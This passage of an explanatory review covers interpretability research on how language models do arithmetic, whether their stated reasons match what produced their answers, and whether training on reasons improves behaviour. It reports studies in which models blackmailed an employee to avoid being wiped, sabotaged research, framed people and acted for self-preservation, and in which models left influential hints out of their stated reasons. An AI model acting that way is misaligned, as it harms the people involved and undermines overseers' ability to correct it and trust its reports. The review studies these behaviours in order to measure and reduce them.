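A model that had only stored "36 + 59 = 95" couldn't do this. It is a kind of transfer, since the same small piece of arithmetic works in settings that look nothing alike. The graphs don't show how Claude recognises that a list of references calls for addition, and Lindsey and colleagues leave that question for future work.

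### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They drew another graph for the conversation that included this question and found the same features behind the 95 as before.

The researchers suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the school method, whereas it learned to add because training strengthened whatever made the right number more probable. Its explanation therefore doesn't have to match the method it uses.

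Claude correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but the explanation doesn't describe what Claude did to get the answer. A model can therefore have a method that works in general and a correct explanation that plays no part in that method. This makes a good explanation only weak evidence that the method is good, and a model that reports its method falsely may still have a good one.

This is a single example, so we can't tell from it how often a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. Claude also had to answer in one word. If it had written out its working, it could have written down the carried 1 and used that text to reach the answer.

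### Many small rules or a set of dials

Two other teams looked at how smaller, open-weight models do arithmetic. They studied some of the same models and described them very differently.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit, the set of connected components that carries out the calculation, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one component with its activity from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer's probability changed a lot, the component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance and needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers.

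Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more probable. Another might respond when the first number is even. Each rule supports many possible answers, and the model produces the right one because the most rules, or the strongest ones, support it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and place it between memorising answers and following an algorithm. It resembles the local rules that some researchers found in Othello-GPT.

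They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. The models could still solve many of the affected problems because other rules supported the right answer. More rules applied to the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than to those it got right, but they supported the right answer slightly less strongly.

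In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and found a method that looks much more like an algorithm. These models represent a number partly as a position on a line, which gives its size, and partly as positions on four dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. Together, the line and dials form a shape they call a generalised helix.

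To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, just as turning a clock's hand three hours on from 11 o'clock gives 2 o'clock. For 36 + 59, the dials would work like this:

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
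| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 more than a multiple of 100 |

A network doesn't store angles directly, but it can store their sines and cosines and combine them with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

The model would need only the last dial if it could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on that dial are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial for 10 they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

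Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this on GPT-J by replacing its internal activity for a number with the activity that their helix predicts. This had 86% of the effect of putting in the real activity. When they removed the helix, the model got worse at addition by about as much as when they removed everything it had represented about the number. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, where a standard statistical summary of the activity worked better. The models therefore probably also represent numbers in some other way.

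### Heuristic or algorithm

The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a heuristic by itself, but it could also be responding to one position on the dial for 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the helix to describe the activity of individual GPT-J neurons. Claude's two paths also fit both accounts, because a rough size and an exact last digit could come from a few narrow rules or from a line and a dial.

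The accounts lead us to expect different mistakes. A model that follows one procedure for every pair of numbers should do about equally well on all of them, apart from errors in reading the dials, while a model that relies on many separate rules may do badly where those rules are weak. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit sums right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%, so neither carries out an exact algorithm without errors.

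The difference between a heuristic and an algorithm is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, based on how many cases a stored item covers. A table of two-digit sums needs 10,000 entries and doesn't cover 100 + 1. The school method needs 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" falls between the two. Hitchcock and Woodward similarly measure the depth of an explanation by the range of changes over which it continues to hold.

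GPT-J's method seems to have a limit at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its representation of numbers changes abruptly there, whereas someone who understands carrying can add three-digit numbers the same way as two-digit ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the school method works on separate digits and these models receive a number such as 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently. They also chose the types of rule themselves, and accept that they may therefore have found the patterns people notice most easily.

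### A network that stopped memorising

The idea of adding on a dial came from a much smaller network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They gave it the answers for about a third of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right and nearly all of the others wrong, so it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, it quite suddenly began to get the other pairs right too.

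The researchers found that the network had learned to add angles. This method had developed gradually while the network's answers still seemed memorised. The memorised answers faded only after the method was in place, so the network contained both for a while.

Large language models can also combine stored associations with multi-step reasoning. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. But the graph of the model's computation also showed a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin, so the answer came partly from a stored association and partly from the two steps.

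In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use findings like these to define internal signs of three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a model has a feature that connects the different ways something can appear. At the next, it also represents facts about how things are connected and keeps track of changes. At the highest, which they call principled understanding, it has a circuit that ties many facts together, so it no longer has to store them one by one.

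Nanda's network reached the highest level for clock arithmetic. It was doing more than memorising, though no test limited to the pairs it had trained on could have shown this. It was still a long way from knowing when clock arithmetic applies, which it never had to work out. Nikankin and colleagues found no sudden change of method in Pythia-6.9B. Its rules built up steadily and were already the main source of its correct answers at the earliest point the researchers examined, about a sixth of the way through training.

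### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Another way to tell recall from a general method is to find which training documents an answer depends on. You could test this directly by removing a document, retraining the model and checking whether its answer changes, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. An influence function uses calculus to estimate the result without retraining. It calculates how the model's parameters would shift if a document counted slightly more in training, and how much that shift would raise or lower the probability of the answer.

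In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 maths questions with step-by-step answers. They then used influence functions to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on each reply.

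For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths questions, this almost never happened, even when the answer was somewhere in the 5 million documents.

The maths answers depended instead on documents that show how to do a calculation. Some questions asked for the slope of a line through two points:

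slope = (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁)

A document that influenced the reply to one of these questions usually influenced the replies to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. For most of the questions, several of the 100 most influential documents gave the procedure as a formula or as computer code. Factual questions didn't share documents in this way. Each document also had less effect on a maths answer than on a factual one, as we would expect if the models had learned the procedure from many sources.

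These estimates rest on several simplifications, but Ruis and colleagues tested them by retraining. In a smaller set of training data, removing the documents their method had ranked as influential lowered the model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random. A more serious limitation is that the 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, so a page with the exact working for one of the questions could have been outside it.

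The results count against the view that these models look up the answers to simple maths problems. They can't show whether a model has learned a procedure as one algorithm or as many heuristics, or whether it can recognise when the procedure fails. For example, the slope formula fails when one point is directly above the other, because x₂ − x₁ is zero. A model that understands what a slope is will answer that the line is vertical, whereas one that has learned only the formula may try to divide by zero. Ruis and colleagues didn't test for that difference.

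### What the tools can miss

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from their graphs for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and their published examples are among the successes. Even those graphs leave out a lot, including what produces the attention patterns that determine how information moves from one word to another. When Claude had to name the opposite of "small", an important step happened through attention, so the graph couldn't show it properly.

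Failing to find a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, it sometimes activated features for the rhyming word before it began the second line. GPT-4o may have lacked this kind of planning when it failed to follow an ABAB scheme. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's planning features in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either Claude hadn't planned the rhyme or the replacement model had no feature for the word. They have stronger evidence for the planning they did find. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time.

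Two of the field's main teams have since stopped trying to explain models completely. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

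One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. As this becomes more common, researchers will learn less from a chain of thought about whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out, and they will depend more on internal evidence.

Some of the newer tools could provide it without a full graph. The "J++ lens" reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the work as preliminary in *Circuits Updates*. In the Dallas example, a tool like this might show "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. Such a translation is easier to read than a graph, but it could be plausible and wrong, like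 Claude's account of carrying the 1. Researchers can check it by changing the activity it describes, as they did with the features for Texas.

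## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its answers

Suppose a chatbot tells someone not to pour water on burning oil, because the water would sink, boil and throw the oil out of the pan. We can ask separately whether that reason is true, whether it produced the answer, and whether it predicts what the chatbot will say about related cases, such as milk on burning oil or water on burning paper.

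A model's stated reason can predict its other answers even when the reason is false or doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. When Claude said it had "carried the 1", it described a correct way to add, but not the one it had used. The explanation would still predict most of Claude's other sums, because both methods usually give the same result. If a model says that all birds can fly, and then says that penguins can, its reason is false but correctly predicts its answer about penguins.

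An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. For causal understanding, it matters more whether the stated reason is true and whether the model's answers to new cases follow it. If both hold, those answers change when the relevant facts change, even if the model can't describe how it reaches them.

### Predicting the next answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned the third question into a test of "counterfactual simulatability". A reader sees a model's answer and explanation, and infers how the model should answer a related question. The researchers then ask the model that question.

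In one example, GPT-4 said that a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But it said that pork belly isn't hard to find there, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect from that explanation.

Chen and colleagues score an explanation in two ways:

precision = inferences that match the model's answers ÷ all inferences the explanation supports

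generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions it covers

Suppose a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, and is then asked whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies "yes" for the three birds and nothing about bats, so the question about bats doesn't count. If the model says sparrows can fly but penguins and ostriches can't, only one of its three answers matches the explanation, so the precision is 1/3. The model's answers are all correct, so the low precision is due to the bad explanation.

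One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words they contain, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one word, "fly", out of three. The other two pairs also share one word out of three, so the generality is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. An explanation that covered a wider variety of questions would score higher.

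On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it explained before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. Guessing would give about 50%. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01), so training a model to give explanations people like may not make the explanations more informative.

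Precision doesn't show how much the explanation helped, though, because a reader might do nearly as well by assuming that GPT-4 will answer correctly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they gain 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement.

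Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the tasks, the model read a short profile of a person and judged, for example, whether that person had heart disease. The related question used another real profile that differed in at most two details. Five language models made the predictions, and the explanations gave a gain of 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used human readers as well as language models, also reached a positive result, according to Mayne and colleagues.

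About nine-tenths of this gain came from information that a different model could supply. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the average gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the others. The rest may reflect knowledge a model has about itself that other models lack.

An average gain can also hide some very misleading explanations. Between about 6% and 15% of a model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle that it shouldn't take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, even though its stated principle implied going straight in both versions.

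### Explanations found by experiment

Someone who tests a model can also explain its answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to look for odd behaviour and then edit the prompt to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code that picks a random number. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" wasn't the maximum. With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, the code could return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed a range of 2 to 9. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30. This showed that the names had misled Gemma, without anyone having to ask it for its reasons.

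Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity could help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the results of such edits. None of them, including one that translates the activity into ordinary text, improved on reading the conversation alone. The translations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This weakens the hope that such tools can replace a full graph of the computation. However, Claude couldn't check the translations in the best way, which is to alter the activity and observe the result.

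Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour or the other model's. The two did equally well whichever model's behaviour they were predicting. This doesn't directly contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because they studied explanations from larger models without this training.

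### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a stated reason produced a model's answer by asking the same question without and then with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They found that hints systematically swayed models' answers, yet the models' chains of thought never mentioned the hints. In 2025 Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

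Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Part of that range may depend on how the cases were classified, because three methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so the rate also depends on which text a researcher reads.

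A model could score 100% on these rates by crediting every hint, whether or not it mattered. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) therefore also counted how often models credited a hint that hadn't affected their answer. They gave 11 commercial models 1,708 questions with a user's suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on.

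They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in those four attempts. They counted it as not influential if the model gave a different answer despite the suggestion, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four attempts. The table shows how often six of the models credited the suggestion in each case. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates, as with the car wash pairs.

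| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |

GPT-5 mini credited the user almost regardless of whether the suggestion had affected its answer, so an ordinary hint test would make it look like the most honest of the six models. GPT-5.5 did best, but it left out nearly half of the suggestions that influenced its answers.

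Suggestions rarely swayed these models. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 influential cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B had 897. Mayne and colleagues see this as a growing problem for hint tests, because researchers have little to measure when a model ignores hints. The 10% in the table therefore describes Claude's behaviour in an unusual situation, not how often its reasons are false in general.

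Running the model several times without the suggestion is important to the method. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that many tests of faithfulness treat a single run as decisive, although a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. With only one comparison, a researcher might attribute a change to the suggestion when it would have happened anyway.

Models can learn to report more accurately whether a suggestion influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own replies, with the final line corrected to match the results of the reruns. The final line's balanced accuracy across influential and non-influential suggestions rose from 49%, about chance, to 86%. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, the reasoning reached 74%, but the final line stayed at 50%, so the improvement would not have helped a user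 who saw only the final answer.

### Editing the chain of thought

A second way to test what produced an answer is to change the model's written reasoning. Young describes a 2023 study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes. If the chain determines the answer, a serious mistake in it should affect the answer. The size of this effect varied a lot from task to task.

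If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, it may have ignored the reasoning or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) reduced this ambiguity in *Position, Not Provenance*, using two models that answer questions about medical scans. They changed one clinical detail in a model's reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "severe", and kept only edits that implied a different answer. They then made the model answer immediately, as if it had written the edited text. LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 73.5% of the time and MedGemma 61.6%, so the reasoning usually affected the answer.

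The rates fell to 33.3% and 55.9% when the same edits appeared as outside evidence, so the result depended on how the text reached the model. Forcing an immediate answer may also exaggerate the chain's normal influence, because the model has no chance to correct the mistake.

### When "acute" becomes "chronic"

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions using 30 kinds of edit. Seventeen changed the chain of thought, and the other 13 changed the question, for example by turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever".

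Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Its written reasoning discussed the acute illness, and the model correctly chose acetazolamide. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in the question, its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and the model chose the same drug.

They looked for this pattern in 10,615 questions in which they had changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed a description of severity. For each question, they recorded whether the new chain mentioned the changed fact and whether the answer changed.

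| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain didn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither the edit nor the clinicians' disagreements gave a clear reason to reject the original answer. Xu and colleagues therefore fault the reasoning chain, which should have reflected the new fact even if the answer stayed the same.

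That criticism clearly applies to the mountain sickness answer, because the chain discussed an illness that the question no longer mentioned. It applies less clearly to a chain that omits the changed fact. If the right treatment is the same at 40 and at 75, a doctor might reasonably leave the patient's age out of the explanation. The clinicians' verdict makes this more likely, since an explanation can often omit a fact that doesn't affect the answer.

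Xu and colleagues checked their word-matching rule with a language model that judged whether the chain used the new fact in any wording, and the figure rose from 72.9% to 74.3%. Paraphrases therefore don't explain the result, but the check doesn't show that the chains needed to mention the fact. A better measure would count only cases where the original chain relied on the old fact. If a chain cites "acute" both before and after the edit, the model has missed something. We can infer little when a chain omits the patient's age after the edit if it never mentioned age before.

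The 16.6% of cases where the answer changed without any mention of the new fact may be more worrying for patients. The two clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one of these cases, changing the patient's age or sex made the answer for a sepsis-like illness non-urgent.

Xu and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence that the chains are "decorative", meaning they don't drive the answer. In one test, corrupting a chain changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. But the models still had the question, so they could solve it again, and some of the edits were mild, such as adding an irrelevant remark or swapping two steps. Bhowal and colleagues got a different result with edits that implied a new answer.

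Nine of the models also did about as well without a chain of thought. The median difference was 0.4 points, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1 points higher when it answered directly. So these models didn't need to write out their reasoning for these exams, perhaps because they could recall many of the answers. A chain of thought may matter more for problems that a model can't solve without intermediate steps.

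The results are weak evidence about the best current models, because the 72.9% rate covers only 11 open-weight models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but didn't store the reasoning chains those models wrote for the edited questions. The rate varied among the small models, and a low rate wasn't always a good sign. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 25.6%, but it got only 24% of the original questions right, and its answer often changed for no stated reason.

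### People misreport their reasons too

In an experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and explained their choice. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts that people strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right but didn't mention its position as a reason. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes a later study in which people chose between two jams and then tasted their choice again. Sometimes the researchers secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. More than half the time, people didn't notice the switch and explained why they preferred the jam they had just been given.

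*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes that these results discredit people's reports, arguing that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection should be able to reveal in the stocking case. There is also evidence that people report their reasons much more accurately for other kinds of choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose 100 times between two homes or two films that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes, and then rate how much each feature had mattered to them.

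The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained each person's choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate about the reasons for them than the participant was, so the participants seem to have had some direct knowledge of how they chose.

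A planted hint, like the position of the stockings, can influence an answer but has nothing to do with its merits. The patient profiles that Mayne and colleagues used are more like the homes, with several relevant features to weigh. Both people and models seem to give more informative reasons when they have such features to weigh. None of these studies gave people and models the same test, so we can't say whose reasons are more informative.

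The human evidence shows that people can be wrong about why they made a choice and still understand the subject. A shopper who misstates why she picked a pair of stockings may know a lot about stockings. Similarly, a model that leaves a user's hint out of its stated reasons may still know why the correct answer is correct.

A model can recite a good explanation without understanding it, just as it can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. But we can use the explanation to choose the next question. If a model says that throwing water on an oil fire is dangerous because the water sinks through the oil and boils, we can ask about milk, which is mostly water, to see whether its advice follows that reason.

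## Training on reasons compared with training on correct behaviour

If a model can use the reason behind a rule, teaching it reasons should help it in situations its training didn't cover. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer in existing models by changing the details of maths problems. Anthropic and several other groups have changed the training instead, so that some models learn only from correct behaviour and others also learn why it is correct.

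### Dilemmas with a tempting way out

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, set out to correct unethical behaviour that Anthropic had found in some models the year before. In one fictional test, a model with the goal of serving American interests handles a company's email. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle stopped. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical action 22% of the time.

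Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on correct behaviour. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, had Claude respond, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then had Claude respond with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses. Claude behaved well in all of these responses too, but spent more of each one reasoning about ethics. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

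In another set, the users rather than the AI faced the dilemmas, and they asked for advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power company wants to relax a rule that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network. The company adopted the rule after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, but attackers now move faster than the staff can. Claude asks what went wrong in 2019 instead of naming a new limit, because its advice depends on whether the reason for the rule still applies. If nobody has fixed the cause, a higher limit would allow more damage.

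| Training examples | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | about the same | 19% |

The advice set worked as well as a set of dilemmas 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that training on dilemmas close to the test didn't improve results on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. We would expect this from a model that had learned how to act in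 one kind of scenario.

The advice set is closer to the tests than it looks, though. Kutasov and colleagues created it by describing to Claude the fault that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asking for relevant principles. The examples differ from the tests in form, but both involve the moral question of whether a good goal justifies breaking rules or escaping oversight.

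Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are weaker evidence than the Sonnet 4 results, because newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the test. Sonnet 4 finished its initial training before Anthropic published the test.

### Reasons or better answers

The drop from 15% to 3% may not be due to the reasons, because the two sets of responses differed in other ways. Sonnet 4 already behaved well 78% of the time in the tests, so many of the 10,000 ordinary responses were probably close to what it would have written anyway. A model learns little from text it was already likely to write. The extra instructions made Claude write less typical responses, which a model learns more from whether or not they contain reasons.

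The ordinary responses also included some reasons. In one, Claude refuses to sabotage a rival system for inspecting ships because doing so "would compromise my integrity". The comparison is therefore between responses with less ethical reasoning and responses with more. The added instructions also described an honest, open and deferential character, and the resulting responses may have taught the model that character along with the arguments.

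The 19% result makes the same problem clearer. To build the advice set, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each answer with an instruction to follow Anthropic's principles, then rewrite it with the relevant principles in view. Training on the drafts gave the 19% result, hardly better than no training at all, while training on the rewritten answers gave 1%. The drafts also answered ethical questions and presumably contained reasons, so the presence of reasons can't explain the difference. The rewrite may have supplied better reasons or made the answers more careful in general.

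One way to test whether explanations in the training answers matter would be to rewrite every answer to the same standard, then delete the explanations from half of them. Another would be to keep the recommended actions but swap in explanations that sound thoughtful and don't support them. If training on the swapped explanations worked just as well as training on the original ones, the model would have learned only to sound thoughtful.

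Varied training data can also help, even when it contains no reasons. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. They took ordinary conversations in which a user asks for something harmful, then added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were never useful. With these additions, the model improved faster on the ethical dilemmas, although the users' requests hadn't changed.

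### Reciting the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues believed that the advice set had taught Claude to reason about ethics, so they tried to teach the principles more directly. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, stories and other texts consistent with its constitution, a long document by Anthropic about how Claude should think and behave. They then trained a model on these texts before its training in conversation. With a large set that emphasised stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

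A model might learn to recite such a document without acting on it. To check, the researchers measured how well many experimental models recalled the constitution, how well they answered open-ended questions about their values, and how often they chose blackmail. Models that recalled more also gave better answers and chose blackmail less often, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

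The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. In the same study, reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

They also found that a model gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The gap remained after they added high-quality conversations to the training, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to believe without fully applying it when asked about its own views.

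A team at Google DeepMind had a similar experience when it adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. After training on documents about Gemini's intended traits, early versions were better at listing the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team eventually improved behaviour in situations unlike those in training, mainly by training on example conversations. The documents helped on most tests, but not all.

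### The same examples after different explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) changes the explanations but keeps the examples the same, so the quality of the examples can't account for the result. A Model Spec, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave. Midtraining here means training a model on documents about the spec after it has learned to predict general text and before it learns from example conversations.

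The simplest experiment used two specs for a model that prefers cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed the preference to valuing affordable things, and the other to valuing American things. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on documents about a different spec, then on identical conversations expressing the cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to favour affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

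The documents might have produced these attitudes by themselves, so Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and on general conversations that weren't about cheese. The values spread less in those models. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes another control, in which the value and the preference appeared together in the documents without an explicit link. This wasn't enough, because the documents had to present the preference as a result of the value. Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment with four separate training runs.

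The experiment shows that an explanation can affect what a model learns from an example, but not that the model can apply the explanation correctly. A model could learn to associate itself with cheap things in general. We could test this by making cream cheese more expensive than Brie. A model that prefers cream cheese because it is affordable should then switch to Brie, while a model that prefers it because it is American should not.

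In a more serious test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They taught the spec to two Qwen models, trained them on short example conversations, and then tested them on dilemmas about their own replacement.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
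| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and examples | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful action. Here the spec discussed the weakness that the dilemmas exploit, so the models had to apply its ideas to a new kind of task but not to a new subject. The advantage of the documents also depended on how many examples the models saw. With 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, although both rates were so close to zero that the test could hardly distinguish the two versions.

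Li and colleagues then compared three specs that shared five rules. One only stated the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split them into many detailed subrules. The researchers made the second and third specs equally long and gave the models the same amount of training on each. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced harmful actions, so explaining a rule isn't the only way to make it generalise.

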